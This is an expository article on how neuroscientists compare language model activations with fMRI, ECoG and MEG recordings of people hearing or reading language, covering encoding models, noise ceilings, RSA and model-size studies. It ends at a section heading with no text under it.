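# Similarity between language model activations and human brain responses to language

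## What is being compared and what would count as human-like processing

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the words of a text, usually to whichever word comes next. To calculate those probabilities, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Neuroscientists can use these activations to predict part of the brain activity of a person who hears or reads the same text. Nobody designed the models for this, and they learn from text alone, without any brain recordings. The match therefore raises the question of whether learning to predict human writing makes a machine process language as people do, or only gives it some of the same information.

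In a typical experiment, a volunteer lies in a scanner at the University of Texas at Austin and listens, with no other task, to "Where There's Smoke", a ten-minute autobiographical story that Jennifer Hixson told for the podcast *The Moth*. The scanner takes an image of the brain every two seconds, in which time the volunteer hears about six words. Each image contains one number for each of more than 80,000 small cubes called voxels, which are 2.6 millimetres on a side. Over the whole story, each voxel yields a curve of about 300 points. LeBel, Wagner and colleagues (2023), in *A natural language fMRI dataset for voxelwise encoding models*, recorded eight people listening to 27 stories, about six hours in total. They played Hixson's story again in each of five sessions to see how much of a voxel's curve repeats and how much is noise.

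The model receives the story as a transcript with a time stamp on every word. In *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023) fed such transcripts to two families of open models, OPT and LLaMA, and saved the activations for each word. They had fMRI recordings of three people who each listened to about 20 hours of stories. For every voxel, they fitted a regression, known as an encoding model, that predicts the voxel's response over time from the activations. They then tested it on a story not used in the fitting and plotted the predicted response over the measured one, averaged over ten hearings. In the well-predicted voxels, some in auditory cortex and some as far forward as prefrontal cortex, the predicted curve follows the measured one.

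The person heard a voice, with its pauses and emphasis, and the model received a string of text. The two inputs shared only the words and their order.

### What the recordings capture

The scanner in this experiment uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in the blood. Active tissue uses oxygen, fresh blood flows in to replace it, and the shift in oxygen alters the magnetic signal. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistics and human brain*, put the peak of this response some 6 to 8 seconds after the neurons fire, when Hixson is already about twenty words further on. fMRI therefore shows to within millimetres where in the brain a signal changes, but very little about the order of events between one word and the next. It is safe and needs no surgery, so healthy volunteers can take part in large numbers. *The “Narratives”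 fMRI dataset for evaluating models of naturalistic language comprehension* pools scans of 345 people, who between them heard 27 spoken stories.

Electrocorticography (ECoG), by contrast, records electrical activity through electrodes that surgeons lay directly on the surface of the brain, with a precision of millimetres in space and less than a millisecond in time. Surgeons don't do this to healthy people. *The “Podcast” ECoG dataset for modeling neural activity during natural language comprehension* (Zada, Nastase and colleagues, 2025) describes nine epilepsy patients under observation in a New York hospital who listened to a 30-minute podcast of over 5,000 words. They had 1,330 electrodes between them, spaced 5 or 10 millimetres apart in the standard grids, and the amplifiers took at least 512 readings a second. Clinicians chose every electrode position for medical reasons alone, so coverage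 differs from patient to patient and leaves out large parts of each brain. Such data are also scarce. *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance*, from October 2026, still uses recordings from the same nine patients.

Magnetoencephalography (MEG) offers millisecond timing without surgery. Sensors around the head measure the faint magnetic fields that arise when many neurons carry current in sync. Locating the source of a field is difficult because many different arrangements of sources could produce the same reading. Zhang and colleagues put the uncertainty at millimetres to centimetres, and add that MEG largely misses currents on the crowns of the brain's folds, including those of the inferior frontal gyrus, which is important for language. Head movement adds to the problem, so in *A 10-hour within-participant magnetoencephalography narrative dataset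 to test models of language comprehension*, Armeni, Güçlü and colleagues (2022) fitted head casts to their participants, only three people, who each listened to audiobooks in ten hour-long sessions. Other groups have recorded more people but collected less data from each. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* uses one MEG collection with 204 people, who read or heard isolated sentences, and another with 27, who heard about two hours of stories.

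### What the model supplies

Language models process text as tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. Each token enters the model as a static word embedding, a list of numbers that is the same in every sentence. The list then passes through a stack of layers, where components called attention heads add information from other tokens. *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* (Kumar, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the phrase "hatch the secret plan". One head in the model BERT tends to link verbs with their objects. When that head updates "plan", it gives "hatch" a large weight, and the new list for "plan" reflects the meaning "scheme" rather than "architect's drawing". A list that depends on the surrounding words is called a contextual embedding.

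These lists are the activations that went into the regression, layer by layer. The smallest OPT model that Antonello and colleagues used has 12 layers, with 768 numbers per token in each. The 30-billion-parameter version they used has 48 layers, with 7,168 numbers per token in each, or about 344,000 numbers per token in total.

Kumar and colleagues distinguish embeddings, which contain linguistic content, from the operations of the attention heads, which add information from the context. Different operations could produce the same embedding.

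The weights, which determine what each head and layer does, start out random. During pretraining, the model guesses the next token (OPT, LLaMA) or a missing one (BERT), and after each round of guesses a procedure adjusts the weights to make the right tokens more probable. Antonello and colleagues report that OPT was trained on 180 billion tokens of text and LLaMA on 1.4 trillion. Commercial chatbots go through further training after this, but the models in the Texas study had only the pretraining. Any similarity between their activations and brain responses must therefore come from the text or the architecture, unless the regression itself produced it.

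### The language network

A person listening to a story processes language, but also hears a particular voice, imagines a scene and wonders what the people in it are thinking. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024), in *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape*, argue that one set of brain areas does the linguistic part and very little else. These areas lie on the outer side of the frontal and temporal lobes, on the left in most people. Researchers can find them in a few minutes of scanning with a task called a localizer. The volunteer reads sentences and lists of pronounceable non-words ("u bizby acworrily mape las pome"), and the researchers mark where the sentences produce the stronger response. They do this separately for each person because the areas' exact positions vary so much that averaging across brains would blur the boundaries between the network and neighbouring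 areas.

Once researchers have located the language network, they can measure what else it responds to. In Fedorenko and colleagues' comparison, language produces at least twice the response of any non-linguistic input or task. Arithmetic, logic puzzles, computer code and music produce little or no response. Evidence from brain damage is consistent with this. People with aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke, can still do mathematics and reason generally if the damage is mostly limited to these areas.

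The language network responds moderately when people judge the meaning of pictures, but patients with severe aphasia can still do this task, which suggests that the response is a by-product. *The role of domain-general cognitive control in language comprehension* summarises earlier experiments that found no response to arithmetic or working-memory tasks in the language regions, except in one region of the left frontal lobe. The network also responds as strongly to a list of unconnected sentences as to a connected passage, so following how the sentences of a story connect must depend on other areas.

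Some neuroscientists reject the idea of a distinct language network. In *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025) call the method circular because it defines the network by its response to language and then reports that the network is selective for language. They also argue that the network appears only when researchers average over many linguistic processes, which are individually spread across the entire brain. The circularity argument seems weaker. Voxels chosen because they respond more to sentences than to non-words could still respond to arithmetic, and Fedorenko and colleagues use separate data to select the voxels and to measure them. Cory Shain and Evelina Fedorenko have since located the network without a localizer, using fluctuations in brain activity in people who were resting or listening to music, according to the Stanford School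 of Humanities and Sciences' *Potential language-specific brain network identified*. The averaging argument is harder to dismiss, because a coherent network could still be one part of a much wider system for language.

The meaning of a good prediction depends on where the voxels are. Antonello and colleagues averaged their results over the whole cortex, where a good prediction may reflect information about scenes or people as much as grammar. Inside the language network, it reflects something narrower. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes formal from functional linguistic competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as knowing that "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep" takes "are" even though the singular "bedroom" is next to the verb. Functional competence is the ability to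 use language to get things done in the world, which draws on reasoning, world knowledge and an understanding of other minds. Saying "You're 15, you can't go to a bar" requires both. The paper ties formal competence to the language network and functional competence to systems outside it. Its judgment that models had mastered formal competence and were patchy at functional competence dates from early 2024 and is out of date, but the distinction does not depend on that judgment.

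The distinction between processing language and reasoning also seems to appear in the match between models and the brain. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) followed eight models through pretraining and compared them with recordings from the language network. The match rose with the models' scores on grammar tests and then levelled off, while their scores on reasoning and world knowledge kept rising. In an interview quoted by the McGovern Institute (2025), Fedorenko calls the network "a glorified parser" and says that thinking happens elsewhere. If she is right, even a perfect match with the language network would leave out much of comprehension. Casto, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?* that understanding a text also requires building a rich mental model of the situation it describes.

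### Shared information, shared organisation, shared algorithm

"The model resembles the brain" can mean several things, and they differ a great deal in strength.

The weakest kind of similarity is shared information. Activations and brain recordings both vary with some of the same properties of the text, perhaps its topic or whether a word is a noun, so each partly predicts the other. An encoding model that uses activations to predict brain responses to new stories is evidence of this.

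Shared organisation also requires the two systems to treat the same things as alike. Suppose there are four sentences, a short and a long one about dogs and a short and a long one about mortgages. Let *t* stand for topic and *l* for length, each either 0 or 1. System A represents a sentence as (10*t*, *l*) and system B represents it as (*t*, 10*l*). Multiplying B's first number by 10 and dividing its second by 10 gives A exactly, so a regression from B to A would score perfectly. Yet the two dog sentences are 1 apart in A and 10 apart in B, while the two short sentences are 10 apart in A and 1 apart in B. A therefore separates sentences mainly by topic, and B mainly by length. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) would detect this difference because it compares the distances themselves, which a regression can rescale.

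Antonello and colleagues write that an encoding model that predicts well across new stimuli "must use similar representations to the brain". This is a fair reading if "similar" means sharing information, provided that nothing in the test has inflated the prediction. Good prediction does not show that the language model and the brain organise information similarly, because an encoding model is a language model plus a regression, and the language model alone may be organised quite differently.

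The strongest claim is that both systems share an algorithm, meaning that they get from the words to the result by the same steps. A sundial and a wristwatch show that this claim can be far from true even when the weaker ones hold. On a sunny day, the angle of the sundial's shadow predicts the position of the watch's hour hand, and nearby times give nearby positions on both. But the shadow moves because the earth turns, while the watch counts the vibrations of a crystal. Readings taken in one garden don't reveal this difference, but it appears if the owner flies three time zones west and sets up the sundial again. The sundial then gives the local time, and the watch is three hours ahead.

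The level of detail at which the steps must match is partly a matter of choice. No language model works like a brain at the level of cells and chips, but anything that handles language does at the level of "words go in, meaning comes out", so the claim worth testing lies somewhere between. In the example of the sleeping dogs, one could ask whether both systems find the subject, register that it is plural, and retain that information past "bedroom" until they reach the verb. A system might also produce "are" without any of these steps if it had merely stored which verb forms tend to follow which strings of words.

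Predicting brain responses is not enough to establish that a model processes language as humans do. Zhang and colleagues take such prediction as evidence that models capture dimensions relevant to human language processing, but ask for behavioural, temporal, causal and biological evidence to support stronger claims about mechanism. The model and humans should have difficulty with the same sentences and produce intermediate results in the same order. Disturbing a step in the model should also have the same effect as disturbing its counterpart in a person. fMRI captures only one image for every six words, so it provides little information about order. The faster recordings from ECoG and MEG are better suited to testing it.

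The difference between these claims affects how well people can predict what AI models will do. People are used to judging a speaker's knowledge and reasoning from how the speaker talks, and Mahowald and colleagues argue that these habits, formed on other humans, become unreliable with language models. If pretraining on human text produced human-like processing, the habits would be more reliable than they fear, and people could expect models to behave in familiar ways in untested situations. If it produces only shared information, a model could match human responses closely on ordinary text and still do something no person would do in a new situation.

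## How the similarity is measured

Researchers usually test for shared information with an encoding model and for shared organisation with RSA. Both methods compare model activations with brain responses to the same text, but they can produce quite different results from the same data.

### Fitting an encoding model

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings. They gave the most weight to an fMRI dataset that Francisco Pereira and colleagues had collected from people reading short passages. In the larger of its two experiments, nine people read 384 sentences from 96 passages. Each sentence stayed on the screen for four seconds, and the scanner took one image in the four-second gap that followed. The participants read every sentence three times, and averaging the three responses gives one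 number per voxel for each sentence.

The researchers then feed the same sentences to a language model and save the activations of one layer. GPT2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 48 layers, each of which produces a list of 1,600 numbers per token. Since a sentence has many tokens but only one brain image, the researchers must combine the tokens' lists into one, a step known as pooling. Schrimpf and colleagues kept only the last token's list. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same recordings in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* and added up the lists for all the tokens.

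Stories are harder to line up with fMRI recordings because each two-second image covers several words and the blood response is delayed. Liu and Kobayashi (2026), in *fMRI Encoding and Decoding with LLMs*, averaged the activations for all the words within each two-second window. To allow for the delay, they gave the regression four copies of these averages, shifted by one, two, three and four images. Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025), in *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, teach a similar method, which predicts the response at 30 seconds from the features at 22, 24, 26, 28 and 30 seconds. Each feature gets a separate weight for each delay, so the regression can fit a slow blood response in one voxel and a faster one in another. With 768 activations and four delays, the regression needs 3,072 weights per voxel. ECoG doesn't have this alignment problem. In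 the data Schrimpf and colleagues used, averaging each electrode's signal over the time a word was on the screen gives one number per word.

The prediction for a voxel is a weighted sum of the activations. Let *X* be a table with a row for each sentence and a column for each activation, *y* the voxel's measured responses, and *w* the weights, one per column. Ordinary linear regression, which Schrimpf and colleagues used, picks the weights that minimise the squared error ‖*y* − *Xw*‖². But with 1,600 weights and only about 300 sentences to fit, it can usually reproduce the responses exactly, noise included, and weights fitted to noise do badly on new sentences. Most other studies therefore use ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights:

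minimise ‖*y* − *Xw*‖² + *α*‖*w*‖²

Here ‖*w*‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. With a single activation *x*, the best weight is Σ*xy* / (Σ*x*² + *α*). If Σ*xy* is 50 and Σ*x*² is 100, the weight is 0.5 without a penalty and 0.25 with *α* = 100. Researchers choose *α* by trying many values on a held-back part of the fitting data.

### Testing it on held-out data

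Researchers then test whether the fitted weights can predict responses that were not used to fit them. Schrimpf and colleagues fitted the weights on 80% of the sentences and tested them on the other 20%. They did this five times, with a different 20% each time.

The measured similarity depends heavily on how researchers pick the test sentences. In a shuffled split they pick them at random, so the second sentence of a passage may be in the test set while the first and third are in the fitting set. A contiguous split keeps each passage, sentence or story entirely in one set. Because fMRI signals change slowly, two images taken a few seconds apart look alike whatever the person is reading, and in a shuffled split this resemblance can raise an encoding model's score. Schrimpf and colleagues used shuffled splits, and much of the later criticism of their results concerns this choice.

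For their contiguous splits, Feghhi and colleagues held out twelve whole passages at a time, each on a different topic. The fitting data could still include other passages on the same topics. For continuous recordings, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* leaving an unused gap between the fitting and test blocks, long enough for the resemblance between neighbouring images to disappear. They also advise filtering the two sets separately, because some filters spread information across time.

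Liu and Kobayashi's three participants each heard one story ten times. The researchers fitted the weights on the odd-numbered hearings and tested them on the even-numbered ones, then did the reverse. The noise differs between the two sets, but the text is the same, so a high score doesn't show that the encoding model would work on another story.

There are two common ways to score the predictions. Pearson's correlation coefficient, *r*, measures how closely predicted values *p* and measured values *y* rise and fall together:

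*r* = Σ(*p* − *p̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / √[Σ(*p* − *p̄*)² · Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²]

where *p̄* and *ȳ* are averages. It is 1 for a perfect straight-line relation and 0 for none. The alternative, out-of-sample *R*², compares the encoding model with someone who always guesses the average response in the fitting data:

*R*² = 1 − (encoding model's mean squared error) / (mean squared error of guessing that average)

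Suppose the measured responses are 10, 20 and 30, the predictions are 1, 2 and 3, and the average in the fitting data was 20. Pearson's *r* is 1, because it doesn't depend on scale. *R*² is −4.67, because the predictions are much further off than a constant guess of 20. Feghhi and colleagues prefer *R*² because it gives the fraction of variance the encoding model explains, and such fractions are easier to compare and subtract. When the predictions have the right scale and average, *R*² is roughly the square of *r*, so a correlation of 0.3 corresponds to about 9% of the variance.

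### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect encoding model would fall short of *r* = 1. It makes the same prediction every time a person hears the same sentence, and the brain recording differs each time. Only the part that repeats is predictable. If *S* is the variance of that part, *N* the variance of the noise in one recording, and *n* the number of recordings that go into the average, the best possible correlation is

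ceiling = √[*S* / (*S* + *N*/*n*)]

Antonello and colleagues used an equivalent formula for their test story, with *n* = 10. If the noise has ten times the variance of the signal, the ceiling is 0.30 for one hearing and 0.71 for the average of ten.

Researchers can't observe *S* directly, so they estimate the ceiling from how well recordings agree. One way is to average half of the repetitions, average the other half, and correlate the two averages. Suppose the correlation is 0.5. Because each half is noisier than the full average, a standard correction, 2*r*/(1 + *r*), raises the figure to 0.67. This is a fraction of variance, so a study that scores with Pearson's *r* must take the square root, which gives a ceiling of 0.82. Maier and colleagues warn that researchers often forget this step. Without it, a raw correlation of 0.4 appears to be 60% of the ceiling instead of 49%.

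Schrimpf and colleagues estimated the ceiling by predicting one participant's responses from those of the others, with the same kind of regression as before, and extrapolating to an infinite number of other participants. The ceiling was *r* = 0.32 for the reading dataset, 0.17 for the ECoG data and 0.20 for a set of fMRI recordings of stories. They then divided each raw correlation by the ceiling. The best models' reported score of about 100% on the reading dataset therefore corresponds to a raw correlation of about 0.32. Its square is 0.10, so the encoding model explains about a tenth of the variance in the responses, and the rest counts as noise. A score of 50% on the same dataset would mean a raw correlation of 0.16 and less than 3% of the variance, which is a quarter of what the ceiling allows.

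Some of those nine tenths may not be noise. Maier and colleagues, who include Schrimpf, conclude that this extrapolation tends to underestimate the ceiling. It assumes that adding more people soon stops helping, and it ignores the extra error from fitting more predictors. They suggest this may be why studies often report scores above 100%. Their evidence comes from mathematical analysis, simulated data, and recordings of people watching an episode of *Sherlock*, so the size of the error in ceilings for language is still unknown. When only a low estimate of the ceiling is available, they recommend reporting a range from the raw correlation to the normalised one, capped at 1. A score of 100% on the reading dataset would then be reported as between 0.32 and 1.

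The figure of a tenth also describes only a typical voxel. Schrimpf and colleagues took the median correlation over each participant's voxels, then the median over participants, and divided the result by a single ceiling. If five voxels had raw correlations of 0.05, 0.20, 0.32, 0.45 and 0.60, and the ceiling were 0.32, the score would be 100%, although the explained variance would range from 0.25% in the first voxel to 36% in the last. Voxels also differ in how noisy they are. If the last voxel could reach a correlation of 0.90, the encoding model would be missing more than half of that voxel's repeatable signal, and the score would still be 100%.

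Maier and colleagues instead divide each voxel's correlation by that voxel's own ceiling before averaging. This is more sensible in principle, but it can give noisy voxels a large influence. A voxel with a raw correlation of 0.04 and an estimated ceiling of 0.02 contributes a score of 200%. Antonello and colleagues mention that random noise pushed some of their voxels above 100%.

### Comparing distances instead

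RSA doesn't predict anything. It asks whether sentences that are close together in the language model are also close together in the brain. Take three sentences, a language model with four activations and a brain area with five voxels:

| Sentence | Activations | Voxel responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The dog slept. | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| The puppy dozed. | 1, 2, 4, 3 | 3, 1, 2, 5, 4 |
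| The bank closed. | 3, 1, 4, 2 | 5, 1, 4, 3, 2 |

The usual measure of dissimilarity between two sentences is 1 − *r*, where *r* is the correlation between their rows. In the language model, the dog and puppy sentences correlate at 0.8, so their dissimilarity is 0.2. It is 0.6 for puppy and bank and 1.0 for dog and bank. For the same pairs, the brain dissimilarities are 0.4, 0.8 and 1.4. RSA then correlates the two lists of dissimilarities, which here gives 0.99. The language model has four numbers per sentence and the brain has five, but this doesn't matter because RSA compares only the dissimilarities.

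Three pairs would fall in the same order for the model and the brain by chance one time in six, so studies use many more. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) compares 180 concepts, which make 16,110 pairs.

The score also depends on how the two lists of dissimilarities are compared. Ren, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?*, tried several measures on 23 models. The instruction-tuned version of the largest LLaMA 3 model they tested scored 0.29 with Pearson's *r* and 0.99 with the cosine, a similar measure that doesn't first subtract each list's average. These dissimilarities are never negative, which raises the cosine even when the lists are otherwise unrelated, so the 0.99 is very little evidence that the model resembles the brain.

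Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a close relative of RSA that starts from similarities. Researchers first subtract each activation's average over all sentences. For every pair of sentences, they then multiply the matching activations and add up the products, which gives a table of similarities *K*. They make a table *L* from the brain responses in the same way and calculate

CKA = Σ*K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ*K*ᵢⱼ² · Σ*L*ᵢⱼ²)

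with the sums running over all pairs, including each sentence with itself. The result lies between 0 and 1. It stays the same if all activations double, but changes if only some of them do.

CKA can therefore detect the difference that regression missed in the earlier example of dogs and mortgages. System A is organised mainly by topic and system B mainly by length. Each predicts the other perfectly, but their CKA is 0.02.

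RSA can also miss a match that a regression would find. Suppose a brain area responds only to sentence length. System A contains everything needed to predict the area's responses, but length contributes just 1% of the squared distance between a short sentence about dogs and a long one about mortgages, so the RSA score would be low. In a real language model, the information needed to predict a brain area's responses may sit in a few dozen activations out of 1,600. RSA also gives one number for a whole area, whereas an encoding model gives a score and a set of weights for each voxel. Dupré la Tour and colleagues use these to map what different parts of the cortex respond to.

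Ryskina and colleagues found that their encoding models scored about equally well for all 15 language models. They attribute this to the flexibility of the procedure, which picked the best layer for each language model and tuned the penalty separately for each division of the data. They added RSA to make differences between the language models easier to see.

### What a language model adds to simpler features

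GPT2-XL's activations will predict the response of a voxel that responds more strongly to long sentences if they carry information about length, but a word count would predict it just as well. Variance partitioning measures how much of the variance in a voxel's response the activations explain beyond what features like word count explain.

The researchers fit three encoding models: one with simple features such as sentence length and static word embeddings, one with the language model's activations, and one with both. Suppose the simple features reach an *R*² of 0.06, the activations 0.08 and the combination 0.09. Then 0.03 is explained by the activations alone, 0.01 by the simple features alone, and 0.05 by either. The simple features therefore account for 0.05 out of 0.08, or 63%, of what the language model predicts. Feghhi and colleagues use essentially this percentage. *Explanations of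 Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) also compares the unique part with the noise ceiling, which has to be squared because *R*² is a fraction of variance. With a ceiling of 0.32, the unique 0.03 would be about 29% of the explainable variance.

Ordinary ridge regression can distort this comparison because it applies the same penalty to all weights, which puts small sets of features at a disadvantage. A single word-count feature might need a weight of 1, for a penalty of 1² = 1. A hundred activations that all rise with sentence length can make the same prediction with weights of 0.01 each, for a total penalty of 100 × 0.01² = 0.01. The regression will therefore rely on the activations even where a word count would be enough, and the word count will look less useful than it is.

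Banded ridge regression solves this by giving each set of features its own penalty:

minimise ‖*y* − *X*₁*w*₁ − *X*₂*w*₂‖² + *α*₁‖*w*₁‖² + *α*₂‖*w*₂‖²

*Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* explains that the procedure can also drop a feature set that doesn't improve predictions, by making its penalty so large that its weights shrink to almost zero. The choice of penalties still depends on noisy data, so the combined encoding model sometimes does worse on the test set than a model that uses only some of its feature sets. Subtracting the smaller model's score from the combined model's score would then give a negative contribution. To avoid this, Feghhi and colleagues compared the best-scoring combination that includes the language model with the best one that doesn't, separately for each voxel.

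The result always depends on which simple features the researchers thought to include. If they leave out a feature that matters, such as a sentence's position in its passage, they may attribute that feature's effect to the language model.

### Choices that can change the result

Researchers make several choices besides the type of split that can raise or lower a score without any change in the language model or the brain.

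Many studies test every layer of a model and report the best one. If the same data are used to choose the layer and to score it, the reported score will tend to be too high, because picking the highest of, say, 48 noisy scores favors layers whose scores were raised by chance. Schrimpf and colleagues reported the best layer, but checked on separate data that the choice held up. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) avoids the problem by averaging over all twelve layers of its models, while Ren and colleagues always used the final layer.

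Pooling affects what information the activations contain. In models like GPT2-XL, each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's list can reflect the whole sentence. A sum over tokens includes all of them, but it can also grow with the number of tokens and so carry information about sentence length, which averaging largely removes. For stories, the words around each brain image must be combined into one list, and *LITcoder* (2025), a software library for encoding models, compares several methods for doing this.

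Researchers also choose how much preceding text to give the language model. Feghhi and colleagues supplied up to 512 tokens for stories, whereas the baseline in *The Capacity of Thought* (2026) uses five words. Liu and Kobayashi supplied only the words spoken in the same two seconds. A contextual embedding computed from so few words can't reflect earlier events in the story, which the listener may well remember.

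Finally, studies differ in how they select voxels. For the reading dataset, Schrimpf and colleagues used the 10% of voxels with the strongest preference for sentences in the localizer task. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) starts from language regions in a standard brain atlas and keeps the 10% of voxels whose responses repeat most reliably. Ren and colleagues picked 1,000 voxels per person at random. Selecting reliable voxels raises the noise ceiling and usually the raw scores. But reliability alone doesn't show that a voxel processes language, because auditory cortex also responds in much the same way each time a person hears the same story.

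## fMRI studies that compare many language models

Before they had good language models, neuroscientists could predict fMRI responses to stories using static word embeddings, which represent each word without its context. Jain and Huth (2018), in *Incorporating Context into Language Encoding Models for fMRI*, tested whether including the preceding words improves these predictions. They used fMRI recordings of six people listening to eleven stories from *The Moth*, about 23,800 words in all. Their language model was an LSTM, an older type of network that processes one word at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier words. They pretrained it on 20 million words of Reddit comments and took 985 numbers per word from each of its three layers. The static embedding they compared it with also had 985 numbers per word, so neither gave the regression more features.

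On a held-out ten-minute story, the LSTM's contextual embeddings gave better predictions than the static embedding in nearly every brain area. The predictions improved as the LSTM received more preceding text, up to about 10 to 15 words. The first layer beat the static embedding even with no preceding words, so part of the gain did not come from context. Pretraining had apparently also produced a better description of single words. To check that context mattered too, Jain and Huth, in separate tests, gave the LSTM random preceding words and swapped the contexts of two occurrences of the same word, such as "dog" in "this is my dog" and "I saw the dog". Both changes made the predictions worse.

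Toneva and Wehbe (2019), in *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing (in the brain)*, extended the result to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Eight people read a chapter of *Harry Potter* in the scanner, one word every half second. Earlier experiments had found that some language areas respond consistently even to unconnected words, while others respond consistently only to connected text. Embeddings of single words mostly predicted activity in the first group of areas. BERT's activations for the last ten words also predicted activity in parts of the second group, where a sentence encoder that averages its words did much worse. This pattern is more informative than a high average score because context improved predictions where earlier experiments suggested it would.

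They also altered BERT by replacing the learned attention in one layer at a time with uniform attention, which gives every word in the context the same weight. In the first six layers, this improved the brain predictions for contexts of up to 25 words. The altered models also beat the original on 8 of 13 tests of grammatical agreement. BERT as a whole predicted brain responses well even though the attention it had learned in its early layers was less useful for this than uniform attention, so a model's good score is weak evidence about any particular operation inside it.

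### Forty-three models and three sets of recordings

Toneva and Wehbe varied one network at a time. They warned that ranking different networks by their scores could be misleading, because the networks may organise their information differently. Schrimpf and colleagues instead ranked 43 models, including static embeddings such as GloVe, recurrent networks such as the LSTM, and transformers such as BERT and GPT-2. They reasoned that if the same kinds of model did well on very different recordings, the pattern would show which properties of a model matter.

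GPT2-XL did best overall. Multiplying its scores by the noise ceilings gives a rough idea of the raw correlations:

| Recordings | People | Material | GPT2-XL's share of the ceiling | Raw correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fMRI, reading | 10 | 627 sentences from short passages | close to 100% | about 0.32 |
| ECoG, reading | 5 | 52 eight-word sentences | close to 100% | about 0.17 |
| fMRI, listening | 5 | stories of about five minutes | 32% | about 0.06 |

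A correlation of 0.06 corresponds to less than half a percent of the variance. Schrimpf and colleagues suggest that the models did badly on stories because they follow the text only locally, while a listener has to keep track of the plot. The main result, that the best models explain nearly all the explainable variance, therefore holds for sentences and short passages but not for stories, which are the closest of these materials to everyday listening.

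Static embeddings such as GloVe did poorly on all three datasets. The middle layers of the transformers predicted brain responses better than the first or last layers. Models that did well on one dataset tended to do well on the others. Across models, the scores from the two reading experiments correlated at 0.94, although some people took part in both. The reading scores correlated at 0.63 with the story scores and at 0.50 with the ECoG scores. The results also held under representational similarity analysis (RSA).

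The researchers then tested which language abilities correlate with brain score. They measured how well each model predicted the next word in a set of Wikipedia articles, after fitting only a simple read-out to its activations. Next-word accuracy correlated with brain score at 0.44 across the 43 models, averaged over the datasets. The correlation was statistically significant for both fMRI datasets but not for ECoG. It also held within each class of model, so the difference between old and new networks did not fully explain it. Scores on a standard set of other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether two sentences mean the same thing, did not correlate with brain score.

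Another dataset contains the reading times of about 180 people who read stories at their own pace, pressing a key for each word. Models with higher brain scores predicted these times better (a correlation of 0.65), and so did models with better next-word accuracy (0.67).

Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that "predictive processing fundamentally shapes the language comprehension mechanisms in the human brain". In their discussion, they more cautiously call it an "intriguing possibility" that evolution and learning have shaped the brain's language system to predict upcoming words, as training has shaped the models, so that it can extract meaning efficiently. They end by calling such models "viable hypotheses" about how the brain does this.

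Next-word accuracy accounts for about a fifth of the variance in brain score across the 43 models (a correlation of 0.44). The models also differed in size, architecture and training text, so a model that predicts words well may match the brain for some other reason. Training many models from scratch on different tasks would be a cleaner test, but the researchers considered it too expensive. Even models with random weights scored well above chance. Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed all three datasets and challenged them, so the scores near 100% and the correlation of 0.44 are both disputed.

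### Larger models

GPT2-XL has 1.5 billion parameters (weights). Schrimpf and colleagues found that larger models generally scored higher, but their large and small models often came from different families. Antonello and colleagues compared six sizes of one model family, OPT, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They used recordings of each listener hearing about 95 stories, which are not among the challenged datasets, and tested the encoding model on stories it had not been trained on.

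For every tenfold increase in parameters, the average correlation across the cortex rose by about 4.4% in relative terms, so a correlation of 0.100 would become 0.104. From the smallest OPT model to the 30-billion-parameter one, the total gain is roughly 10%, although the abstract gives about 15%. The best LLaMA model did about a further 5% better. More brain data had a far larger effect. With the smallest OPT model, using ten times as many stories for fitting raised the score by 122%.

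The gains stopped beyond 30 billion parameters. Antonello and colleagues attribute this to the regression, which needs more weights for larger models because they have more activations per layer. With four time delays, the regression needs 28,672 weights per voxel for the 30-billion-parameter model and 49,152 for the largest model, but only 33,000 brain images were available for fitting. When there are more weights than images, the regression has trouble separating useful activations from useless ones. If this explanation is right, the plateau results from the amount of scanning and is little evidence about whether still larger models resemble the brain more.

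The 30-billion-parameter model came close to the noise ceiling in the precuneus and higher auditory cortex, which left little room for improvement there. There was still plenty of room in the angular gyrus, which many researchers associate with meaning. The researchers also found that an encoding model could score well without tracking the story. A context of only 64 tokens occurs near the start of a story, and responses in some voxels drift during the first minute of a scan. The encoding model could learn to predict this drift from the length of the context, which inflated performance by up to 20%. The researchers therefore excluded the first 100 seconds of each test story from the scoring.

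AlKhamissi and colleagues found no benefit from size in eight Pythia models, which ranged from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They objected that wider layers give the regression more features to choose from, so they used the same number of activations from every model. They selected these with a localizer, similar to those neuroscientists use with people, that picked the activations responding most strongly to sentences compared with non-words. With the number of features fixed, the average score fell slightly from 1 billion parameters upwards.

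Width alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because Antonello and colleagues found that extra width was a disadvantage in their own data. The choice of brain areas may matter more. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked only at the language network, whereas Antonello and colleagues averaged their scores over the whole cortex. A larger model may carry more information about scenes, people and events without carrying more about grammar. Neither study tested this directly.

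### The amount and kind of training

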